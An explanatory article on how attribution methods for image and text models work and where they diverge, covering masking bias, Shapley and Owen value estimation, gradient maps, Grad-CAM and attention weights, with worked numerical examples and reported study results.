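Painting patches black instead of dropping them can distort a transformer's answers too. Sridhar and colleagues studied a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking pushed the answers towards "healthy" even when they did not mask the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

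They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer with and without masking:

bias = Σ q(c) × ln[q(c) / p(c)]

Here p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the same share for masked inputs. If a model calls half of the complete scans healthy and 90 percent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If masking leaves the shares unchanged, the bias is zero. The measure counts some reasonable answers as bias, because random masks sometimes cover the tumour and "healthy" is then a sensible answer.

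Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes little compute. It leaves the model unchanged and adds a small linear adjustment to its logits, fitted so that the prediction for a masked input matches the prediction for the complete one. Fitting a separate adjustment for each level of masking works better than using a single one. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model or changing its architecture did, and it preserved the model's accuracy. An adjustment for two classes has only six parameters, but one for 1,000 classes has about a million and may overfit. The corrected plot also explains the adjusted model, which differs slightly from the one that made the original prediction.

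Masked text causes similar trouble, even in models that learned to fill in masked words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that such models are usually pretrained with only 12 or 15 percent of tokens masked, while removal methods may mask anything up to the whole text. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into a classifier, normally uses no masks, so the model can lose its ability to handle them. They tested this with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. When every token is masked, the only information left is the length of the text, and a classifier should still do at least as well as always choosing the most common class, but RoBERTa did worse after ordinary fine-tuning.

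### Training a model to expect masks

Madsen and colleagues addressed this problem by masking tokens during fine-tuning. They left half of the examples in each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each of the others. On 16 datasets, the resulting classifiers did as well as ordinary classifiers on complete texts. In a statistical test of the network's internal activity, masked texts were consistently in line with the training data, apart from a few datasets at 100 percent masking. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to converge on two artificial datasets.

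In these classifiers, attributions made by masking tokens were more faithful than those based on gradients. Madsen and colleagues could not compare attributions for these classifiers with those for ordinary ones, because their faithfulness test relies on masking. They therefore based their claim that the training makes attributions more faithful partly on argument.

Training on partly masked texts also changes what an attribution means. The classifier learns to make the best guess from the remaining words, which is close to the conditional expectation at the start of SHAP's derivation. In the case of A and B, it would learn to rely on B whenever A is masked, so B would get 0.25 even if the model ignored it whenever A was visible. This score would reflect behavior the model learned rather than an artifact of strange inputs, but a reader could still wrongly conclude that the model used B for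 the complete input.

In August 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that applies the idea in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model and report all the results below in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They build such models, so they have an interest in concluding that the approach works. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns by restoring masked tokens and writes by filling in blocks of 64 of them, so the mask token comes to represent "no information at this position". Most language models predict the next token from the ones before it and never see a mask.

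The paper sets two conditions for a faithful attribution:

- Agreement: the attribution must predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes. If a word has an attribution of 2 for a logit, masking the word should lower the logit by about 2.
- Validity: the intervention must be of a kind that the model met in training.

Replacing words with an arbitrary baseline fails this standard on validity, and plain gradients fail it on agreement because they describe the effect of tiny changes, not of removing a word.

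Masking a word is probably a valid way to remove it from Steerling-8B's input, because the model was trained with masks at every position and at widely varying rates. Guide Labs continued to mask the user's messages as well as the model's replies when training it to follow instructions. It is less certain that the model's word attributions agree with the effect of masking. The paper defines a token's attribution as the change in the logit when a mask replaces it, but calculates it with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The two can differ. When either of two words is enough for the verdict, as with "lovable" and "impressive", masking one changes nothing, yet integrated gradients still divides the credit between them. Integrated gradients also uses numerical blends of the mask and the word, which the model was not trained on. None of the paper's four interpretability measures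 compares a word's attribution with the effect of masking it. All four concern the model's internal concepts, for which agreement is exact by design.

Heavy masking also hurt the model's performance. During pretraining, the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20 to 80 percent. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter. Guide Labs attributed the drop to heavy masking and tested this with two short further runs from the same checkpoint. MMLU accuracy was 41.6 percent with masking rates spread evenly and 28.0 percent with rates around 80 percent. Accuracy reached 46.4 percent in a longer run with even masking and more mathematics and code.

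The Steerling-8B base model averages 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size average between 48.2 and 67.3 percent, though they used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averages 33.6 percent on a different set of six benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B at 27.9 but far behind LLaMA3 8B at 55.4. It is unclear from the comparison how much of the gap comes from masking, since Steerling-8B also differs in its data, amount of computing power and concept layer. Also, only people who can train the model can use this remedy. Anyone explaining an existing model still has to choose a baseline that may never have appeared in its training data.

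## How are Shapley values estimated for a whole image or document?

The exact Shapley formula needs the model's output for every coalition, meaning every choice of which pixels or tokens to keep and which to hide. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels and therefore 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ coalitions, a number with 15,105 digits. A document of 500 tokens has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Grouping the pixels into 20 superpixels cuts the number to about a million, which is feasible with a fast model, but then the plot can't show anything smaller than a superpixel. For finer plots, software estimates the Shapley values from a limited number of model runs, and each estimation method has its own errors.

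### Sampling random orders

A part's Shapley value is its average effect on the model's output over all orders of restoring the hidden parts, so software can estimate it from a random sample of orders. For each order, the software runs the model with every part hidden, then restores the parts one at a time and runs the model again after each. It averages each part's effects over the sample.

One order of n parts takes n + 1 runs and measures each part's effect once. The estimates are correct on average, but their typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. In the sickness score, for example, each order gives fever either +5 or −3, both 4 away from the true value of 1, so the typical error is 0.4 after 100 random orders and 0.2 after 400. These errors come from interactions between parts. If a model only added up its inputs, each part would have the same effect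 in every order, and one order would be enough.

If each pixel is treated separately, even one order takes 50,177 model runs. The effects within an order always add up to the output minus the base value, so the estimates satisfy completeness even when they are badly wrong. Lundberg and Lee describe an older version that samples separately for each part, uses two runs per measurement, and gives estimates that need not add up exactly.

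### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's own method, Kernel SHAP, estimates all the attributions together. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for partly hidden inputs. The fitted sum predicts that a coalition S has the output φ₀ plus the attributions of the parts in S. Kernel SHAP chooses the attributions that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible, after multiplying each error by this weight:

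π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. A picture with four superpixels has these weights:

| Superpixels kept | Number of coalitions | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 / (4 × 1 × 3) = 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 / (6 × 2 × 2) = 1/8 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 / (4 × 3 × 1) = 1/4 |

The formula divides by zero for the empty and the complete picture, so both get infinite weight. The fit must therefore match the model's outputs for these two pictures exactly, which guarantees completeness.

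The phrase "not good" shows how the fit produces Shapley values. The sentiment model gave "not" alone a score of −1, "good" alone +2 and the phrase −2. The two attributions must add up to −2, and the fit gives each single-word score the same weight, 1/2. The best fit is −2.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", the same Shapley values as before. Each value differs from the word's separate score by 1.5, and any other division of −2 has a larger total squared error. LIME fits the same kind of sum but uses heuristic weights, so it generally doesn't produce Shapley values.

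Kernel SHAP would be exact if fitted to all 2ⁿ coalitions, but it is designed to use a sample of them. Each run helps to estimate every attribution. Lundberg and Lee tested the method on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used only 3 of 100, with 200 repeats for each number of runs. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs than order sampling for similar accuracy, especially with a penalty that pushes small attributions towards zero. They compared it with the version of order sampling that treats each part separately, so its advantage may be smaller over the version that needs fewer runs. The penalty also suits models that use few inputs, and could erase real effects in a model that uses many inputs weakly.

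Kernel SHAP still needs many model runs to score single pixels. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 runs to explain a handwritten digit of only 28 by 28 pixels.

### The Partition explainer

For images and text, the SHAP package uses a different method by default, which SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes. It starts with large regions and divides only some of them further. The source file SHAP's *_partition.py* gives the procedure, which for an image works as follows:

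1. Build a tree of regions by cutting the picture in half, then cutting each half in half, and so on down to single pixels.
2. Run the model on the complete picture and on the fully hidden one.
3. Run it on each half alone. Credit each half with the average of its effect on the hidden picture and its effect when the other half is present.
4. Cut the region that has the largest effect on the output, after multiplying by a weight that halves at each level of the tree. Each cut takes two more runs.
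5. When the budget runs out, by default after 500 runs, spread the credit of each uncut region evenly over its pixels.

Suppose a model's score is 0 when the whole picture is hidden, 0.9 when all of it is visible, 0.6 when only the left half is visible and 0.1 when only the right half is. Revealing the left half adds 0.6 if the right half is hidden and 0.8 if it is visible, so the left half's Shapley value is the average, 0.7. Revealing the right half adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is 0.2.

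Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the general rule as a recursion. Let Q be the set of regions already present, T the region that contains pixel i, and T₁ and T₂ its two halves, with i in T₁. Then the pixel's value is

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁)

and, once the cutting stops,

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = [v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q)] / |T|

The results are Owen values, Guillermo Owen's 1977 extension of Shapley values to games in which the players already belong to teams. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* notes that the version with teams inside teams is also called "Winter values". A pixel's Owen value uses only combinations in which each region in another branch of the tree is either wholly present or wholly absent. With eight parts in three levels of pairs, each part's Owen value is an average of 8 changes in output, compared with 128 for its Shapley value.

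The choice of teams can change the values. In the earlier example of three words that add 6 to the output only when all are present, each word has a Shapley value of 2. If the tree first separates the third word from the other two, the third word gets 3 and the others get 1.5 each. SHAP's documentation says Owen and Shapley values are the same for linear models. It also describes grouping related parts as an advantage, because a group's total credit doesn't depend on what the model does when only some of its members are present.

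Grouping parts into regions greatly reduces the number of runs. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) give the example of 50 parts, which have 2⁵⁰ coalitions, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. They count only 2²⁺⁵⁺⁵ = 2¹² = 4,096 evaluations if the parts form 2 regions, each with 5 smaller regions of 5 parts.

Using a tree does not by itself reduce the number of model runs enough to score single pixels. Exact Owen values for a balanced tree require a number of runs roughly equal to the square of the number of parts, or about 2.5 billion for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Each further level of cuts roughly quadruples the number of runs. Cutting the whole photograph four levels deep takes 170 runs and produces 16 blocks of 56 by 56 pixels, and a fifth level would bring the total to 682. With a limit of 500 runs, some regions can therefore be cut into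 smaller blocks only if others are left large.

### Cuts that follow the image

The SHAP package cuts images along horizontal and vertical lines, whatever the picture shows. A cut through the middle of an egret puts half of the bird in a region with water and half in a region with sky, and separating the bird from both takes many more cuts. LIME's superpixels follow the colours in the picture, but LIME fixes them in advance and can't divide a superpixel that turns out to matter.

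Rashid and colleagues' method, ShapBPT, combines superpixels that follow the image with a tree that the software can refine. It builds the tree from the bottom up. Starting with single pixels, it repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the lowest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

until one region covers the picture. This takes no runs of the model. ShapBPT then works down the tree in the same way as the Partition explainer. The colour term matters most. Without it, the best overlap between the highlighted pixels and the object's outline fell by 24 percent in a test on 100 images. Dropping the perimeter term cost about 4 percent.

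The ShapBPT paper compares methods on seven tasks, including image classification with a ResNet50 and two vision transformers. With the same number of model runs, ShapBPT generally scored higher than SHAP's grid on overlap with object outlines and on how the output changed as the highlighted pixels were added or removed. The grid did slightly better on one of the four scores for the ResNet50.

Overlap with an object's outline is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a classifier may rely on only part of the object or on its background. Rashid and colleagues therefore also tested an artificial model whose output is the share of the object's pixels left in the picture. The correct attributions for this model are known, and ShapBPT approached them with far fewer runs than the grid did. This is good evidence that ShapBPT finds outlines faster, but the artificial model has no interactions between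 pixels. In a real network with interactions, the two trees can give different Owen values, so their maps might disagree even with unlimited runs.

Twenty graduate students also ranked maps of four images by how much each helped them understand the prediction. They put ShapBPT first in 51 percent of the rankings, the gradient-based method Grad-CAM in 33 percent, LIME in 10 percent and SHAP's grid in 6 percent. ShapBPT's lead over the grid was statistically significant, but its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME were not significant at the usual 5 percent level. The students liked ShapBPT's crisp outlines, a preference that reflects how plausible the maps look to people.

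O-Shap, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses both the picture and the model to build its tree. It finds edges in the picture, runs the model on each enclosed region alone, and merges neighbouring regions with similar scores. The aim is that a region the model recognises as a dog stays recognisable when merged into a larger one. Their proof that the tree has this property assumes that a merged region scores about the average of its pieces. This may not hold for a deep network, since two halves of a face may each score low while the whole face scores high.

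They compared O-Shap with other methods for a ResNet50 on photographs with known object outlines:

| Measure | SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.338 |
| Share of attribution inside the object | 0.566 | 0.569 |
| Agreement with a box around the object | 0.615 | 0.471 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 2.52 |

O-Shap matched outlines better than plain SHAP, but plain SHAP was clearly better on boxes. The version of SHAP that Zhou and colleagues timed must have been an approximation. They say that SHAP's running time grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but in their timings an image with 64 times as many pixels took only about 2.6 times as long. O-Shap's time grew at least fivefold over the same range. None of the measures in the table compares an estimate with exact Owen or Shapley values.

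### Using the network's structure

Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with Kernel SHAP, avoids running the model on thousands of coalitions. A deep network consists of many simple calculations, and exact Shapley values are easy to find for some of them. In a weighted sum, for example, an input's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from its average, if the inputs are independent. Deep SHAP combines these small results:

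1. Run the network on the real input and on a reference input, and note the values at every stage.
2. For each simple calculation, find the Shapley value of each input and divide it by that input's change from the reference. This gives a multiplier.
3. Work backwards from the output, multiplying the multipliers along each path and adding the paths together.
4. Multiply each pixel's total by the pixel's change from the reference.

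The backward pass covers all pixels at once, so the amount of computation barely depends on the number of pixels. The SHAP package uses many reference inputs instead of one, which adds computation. Deep SHAP also needs access to the network's internals.

Combining exact Shapley values for a network's parts does not always give exact values for the whole network. Consider a network that calculates h = 2a + b − 1 and outputs h if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The input is a = b = 1, and the reference is a = b = 0. As h rises from −1 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 2, so the last step has a multiplier of 2/3. Deep SHAP therefore assigns 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33 to a and 1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.67 to b. The network outputs 1 when only a is 1 and 0 when only b is 1, so the exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 2, the total change in output, so a completeness check would not detect the error.

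Learned estimators do most of the computation during training. ViT Shapley, which Ian Covert, Chanwoo Kim and Su-In Lee introduced in 2022, trains a second vision transformer to predict the Shapley values of a picture's patches for the classifier being explained. The training uses the same weighted regression as Kernel SHAP, spread over many pictures and random coalitions, so it doesn't need exact Shapley values as examples. Explaining a new picture then takes a single run of the second network. That network can make mistakes, particularly on pictures unlike its training data, and checking a map still requires running the classifier on many coalitions.

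### Blocks, speckle and blank regions

The number of model runs limits how finely the Partition explainer can divide an image. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 runs and shows an egret map made with 100, which is enough for 49 cuts. The edges of the coloured blocks are where the software cut the picture, and need not match any boundary that the network responds to. The software also divides each block's credit evenly over its area, so a uniform red doesn't mean that every pixel in the block matters equally. The same page shows a finer map made with 5,000 runs, but that map hides regions by blurring instead of inpainting, so the extra runs don't explain every difference between the two.

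A region that the software never cuts may contain important details. If one part of it raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the region as a whole leaves the score unchanged. The software will then cut other regions first, and the plot may leave this one blank when it should show a red patch and a blue patch.

Displaying more classes can also change the blocks, because the software uses the same cuts for every class and chooses them by the largest change in any class's score. For example, adding "flamingo" could change the blocks in the map for "American egret".

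Order sampling and Kernel SHAP produce random speckle instead. A reader can check for it by rerunning the calculation with different random coalitions, since patches that change colour between plots are probably noise. The Partition explainer makes nearly the same cuts every time, so rerunning it reveals little. Raising the budget or trying a different tree is more informative.

Deep SHAP can also produce odd patches, and *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* warns that these may come from the approximation rather than the network. It also shows two plots of the digit 2 whose colour scales differ about tenfold, so the same shade of red can represent a strong effect in one plot and a weak one in the other.

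### How much can a limited number of runs reveal?

A better algorithm can't always make up for too few model runs. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats an explanation as a message transmitted from the model over a noisy channel. Each run on a partly hidden input provides a limited number of bits of information about which parts matter, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

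If k of d parts matter and every set of k parts is equally likely, identifying the right set takes

log₂ C(d, k) bits

where C(d, k) is the number of such sets. If the number of runs times the most information one run can carry is less than this, no method can reliably find the exact set. As the problem grows, the chance of success falls towards zero, however cleverly the method chooses what to hide or analyses the outputs.

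Suppose that 5 of 60 superpixels matter. Identifying them takes about 22 bits. The same area in a picture of 10,000 pixels covers about 833 pixels, and identifying those takes about 4,100 bits. With 800 runs, each run would have to supply more than 5 bits. In Karakaya and Ercetin's model, a run supplies at most

½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits

If the signal variance is 100 times the noise variance, this is about 3.3 bits, so the superpixel map is possible but the pixel map is not. But if only five pixels mattered, about 60 bits would be enough to find them among 10,000. So the limit depends on both how many parts matter and how finely the software divides the picture.

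Karakaya and Ercetin count interactions between parts as noise, because they make the outputs differ from a simple sum of the parts' effects, whereas the Shapley value includes a share of every interaction. By their definition, a trained classifier can be noisy even though it usually gives the same output for the same input. Their result is also about finding the exact set of important parts, so it doesn't rule out a rough map that puts most of the red in the right area.

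They tested the theory on simulated models. With 12 parts, of which 2 mattered, an exhaustive search began to succeed at about the predicted number of runs. A regression like LIME's, which benefits from assuming that few parts matter, needed more runs, and one like Kernel SHAP's needed even more. In another test, the model summed the brightness of an astronaut's face in a photograph and added some random noise. With 300 runs, the estimated map matched the face well when the picture had far fewer than 150 superpixels, but the match collapsed as the number of superpixels approached 300. Some of this collapse may come from the regression they used, since 300 outputs can't determine more than 300 separate attributions without further assumptions.

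One such assumption is that the pixels that matter in a real picture tend to lie next to each other, which leaves far fewer possible sets than the formula includes. Methods that use superpixels or trees rely on this, and can find a bird with a few hundred runs when they group its pixels together. They do worse when the important detail is small and scattered, or when the object and its background have the same colour. Karakaya and Ercetin suggest that similar limits apply to text, where splitting a document into more tokens makes it harder to explain with a fixed number of runs, but they have not tested this.

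## How do gradient, Grad-CAM and attention maps differ from Shapley plots?

Shapley estimates for an image or a long text take hundreds or thousands of model runs. Gradient maps, Grad-CAM and attention maps need much less computation because they use numbers from inside the network. They also measure different things, so they may not match a Shapley plot even when every calculation is exact.

A small function makes the differences easy to check. Suppose a sentiment model's score is

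f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

where x₁ is 1 if a review contains "lovable", x₂ is 1 if it contains "impressive", and each is 0 otherwise. Either word alone brings the score to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a tiny network with this behaviour to show how attribution methods can fail. For a review with both words, and a baseline with neither, the methods give these results:

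| Method | What it measures | Attribution of each word |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change to one input | 0 |
| Gradient times input | The gradient multiplied by the input's value | 0 |
| Removing one word | Effect of losing that word alone | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Effect of the word as both inputs rise together from the baseline | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | Average effect of adding the word, over both orders | 0.5 |

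### Gradients at a single point

At (1, 1) the inputs add up to 2, well above the limit of 1, so a tiny change to either has no effect on f and both gradients are 0. This is called saturation. It also explains the zeros for removal, since the sum is still 1 after one word is removed. The zeros correctly describe the effect of a tiny change and of removing one word, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that neither word contributed to the score.

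Gradient times input multiplies each input's value by its gradient. In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, this gives each input's exact contribution compared with a baseline of zero. In a deep network, it extrapolates from the slope at one point, so the contributions it gives can be badly wrong. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs x − 10 when x is above 10 and 0 otherwise. As x passes 10, the output barely changes, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to about 10.

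Gradient maps of photographs often look like random speckle, because the gradient can change greatly between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the image. *Saliency Maps* gives 50 as the recommended number of copies. The averaged map still shows how the model's output responds to small changes in the image, not to the removal of parts of it.

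Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The usual gradient calculation works backwards from the output and stops at any ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also stops at any ReLU where the backward signal is negative. This makes the maps crisper, but they can miss parts of the input that lower the score, and their values no longer measure the effect of any particular change.

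They can also depend on how a network computes its output. For inputs between 0 and 1, these two networks both compute f:

- 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

At (1, 1), guided backpropagation gives each word an attribution of 0 in the first network and 1 in the second, although the two networks always give the same score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that attributions should be the same for any two networks with identical outputs. Plain gradients meet this condition, but guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT, which Deep SHAP builds on, do not.

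### Integrated gradients and the Shapley value

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method averages gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input. For f, the path runs through the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. Each word's gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in each input, which is 1, gives each word an attribution of 0.5.

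The Shapley value also averages over paths. Each order of adding the words is a path that raises one input from 0 to 1 before starting on the next. With two inputs, these paths run along the edges of a square, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. If each input is cut into 1,000 small steps and the 2,000 steps are added in random order, both inputs rise at about the same rate, so nearly every order stays close to the diagonal. As the steps get smaller, the total Shapley value of each input's steps approaches its integrated gradient. Economists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley value, after work Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, and use it to divide costs.

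Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on f but not on every function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Along the straight path from the baseline, x₁ is the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

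For images, integrated gradients takes much less computation than Shapley values. It usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, while even a single random order for Shapley values takes one model run per pixel. It also avoids patchwork images with some pixels present and others missing. But its path from a black baseline passes through very dark copies of the photograph, which may be just as unlike the training data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, any other smooth path between the same two points would also satisfy completeness, but could divide the credit differently.

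As with SHAP, the first claim that integrated gradients was unique had to be corrected. Other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved uniqueness under four revised sets of axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward calculation before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that record how strongly each filter responds at each place in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine them as follows:

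1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps, Aₖ.
2. Calculate the gradient of the class's logit for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get a single weight, αₖ.
4. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero: ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ).
5. Stretch the result to the size of the image and lay it over the photograph.

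In the networks used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, which is why Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs. Because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, its maps can't show evidence against the class.

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to produce different maps for different classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer", while Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Grad-CAM's maps also looked much like those made by covering parts of the image, but took far less computation.

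However, Grad-CAM does not measure the effect of removing a region, and saturation affects it too. If x₁ and x₂ were the two cells of a feature map, both gradients at (1, 1) would be 0 and the Grad-CAM map would be blank.

The averaging in step 3 causes a more serious problem. Suppose a feature map has two cells, 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and the class score depends only on the left cell. The gradients are 1 and 0, so the weight is their average, 0.5. Grad-CAM then gives 0 to the left cell and 0.5 to the right one, which doesn't affect the score.

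Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that this happens in a realistic network. They built an image classifier that could not use the bottom 24 percent of the picture by fixing the relevant weights at zero. The correct class was among its top five answers for 87.0 percent of images, compared with 90.4 percent for an unrestricted version. They then made two sets of 100 images with one animal in the usable area and another of the same kind in the unusable strip. They measured how much of a map's intensity fell in the strip, on a scale where 0 means none and a uniformly coloured map would score about 49. Grad-CAM scored about 22 on both sets.

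HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of an average gradient, scored 0. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that HiResCAM's maps reflect the locations used by any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network has more than one such layer, and there HiResCAM left the bottom 61 percent of every map blank, including a large area that could affect the output.

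### What attention weights measure

Attention is a step in which a network updates its representation of one token by taking a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights add up to 1, and an attention map shows them as colours. The map shows which tokens this step drew on, not how the output would change if a word were missing.

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has many layers of attention. Attention rollout combines them into one map. For each layer, it averages the attention weights with a map in which every token attends only to itself, because a transformer also carries each token's existing representation forward. It then multiplies the layers together:

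rollout = Π (A + I) / 2

Here A is a layer's table of attention weights and I is the table in which tokens attend only to themselves. Suppose in each of two layers the second token has an attention weight of 0.6 on the first token and 0.4 on itself, while the first token attends only to itself. Averaging A and I raises the second token's weight on itself to 0.7 in each layer. After two layers, 0.49 of the second token's information is its own and 0.51 comes from the first token.

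This calculation doesn't use the class being explained. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compared how several methods rank a text's tokens for different classes. Raw attention and rollout gave almost identical rankings whatever the class, so a map for "positive" would look much like one for "negative". Methods that multiply attention by gradients gave clearly different rankings for different classes.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the score back through the whole network, not just its attention weights. It divides the score among the units in the layer below, then repeats this down to the input, keeping the total the same. Its original form is closely related to gradient times input, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. AttnLRP (2024) adds rules for attention. For example, when a network multiplies an attention weight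 by a token's information, AttnLRP divides the credit equally between the two. This resembles how the Shapley value splits an interaction, but AttnLRP applies fixed rules inside the network instead of averaging over coalitions of words.

### Does attention explain a prediction?

Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (February 2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The networks had an attention step near the end. One network gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01, and its attention map highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace found a very different set of attention weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the score at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

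They also measured the rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 means both rank the words in the same order and 0 means no relation. It averaged 0.37 on a large set of film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. It was around 0.65 on both datasets for a simpler network that did not mix information between words before the attention step.

Simple arithmetic can explain why changing the attention weights may have no effect. If the output is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where the weights a₁ and a₂ add up to 1 and both inputs are 1, the output is 1 whatever the weights are. Similarly, in a recurrent network, the representation of "was" may contain information from "waste" a few words away, so moving attention between them could make little difference.

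Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace's conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They also argued that a fair test must consider the whole model, whereas Jain and Wallace had changed only the attention weights. They proposed four other tests, including replacing the learned weights with equal ones and training a complete model to have different attention. They also found alternative weights, but these performed poorly in a simple diagnostic test, which suggests that the learned weights contained useful information that the alternatives lacked.

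The reply weakens the claim that attention is never an explanation, but does not establish that attention maps are faithful. A low correlation with gradients does not show that attention maps are wrong, since gradients miss both words in the review with "lovable" and "impressive". The stronger objection is that information can reach the output without passing through attention. Sundararajan and colleagues had already made this point about recurrent networks in 2017, and it applies to transformers too, because each layer also carries information forward without attention.

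Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, regards attention as at best a partial attribution, and names rollout and relevance propagation as the main methods designed for transformers. Attention can still help with diagnosis. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) suggests using it to notice when a model focuses on the wrong part of the data, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from attention patterns. It makes sense to treat such a pattern as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input.

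### How often do the methods disagree?

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of data.

For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, two closely related methods that scored the same superpixels, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

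For news articles, they compared the 11 highest-ranked words from each pair of methods. For most pairs, fewer than 10 percent of these words were in the same position on both lists. This measure is strict, since moving every word down one place would reduce it to zero even though ten of the 11 words would still be on both lists. Ignoring position, plain gradients and gradient times input shared 61 percent of their top words.

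*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.96 between integrated gradients and gradient times input. Plain gradients had almost no correlation with either, or a slightly negative one. The paper points out that agreement between two related methods does not establish that either is faithful.

Practitioners often have no good way to choose between methods that disagree. In a separate online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86 percent of responses about resolving disagreements described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted not knowing what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more. That would give users more consistent maps, but not necessarily more faithful ones. For example, gradients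 and single-word removal agree perfectly on f, yet both give zero to the only two words that produce the score.

### When is disagreement an error?

The 0 and 0.5 in the table are both correct, because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking for such differences before treating a disagreement as evidence about the model:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts.
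2. Compare their baselines and their ways of removing a part.
3. Repeat each calculation with a larger budget to see how much of the difference is approximation error.
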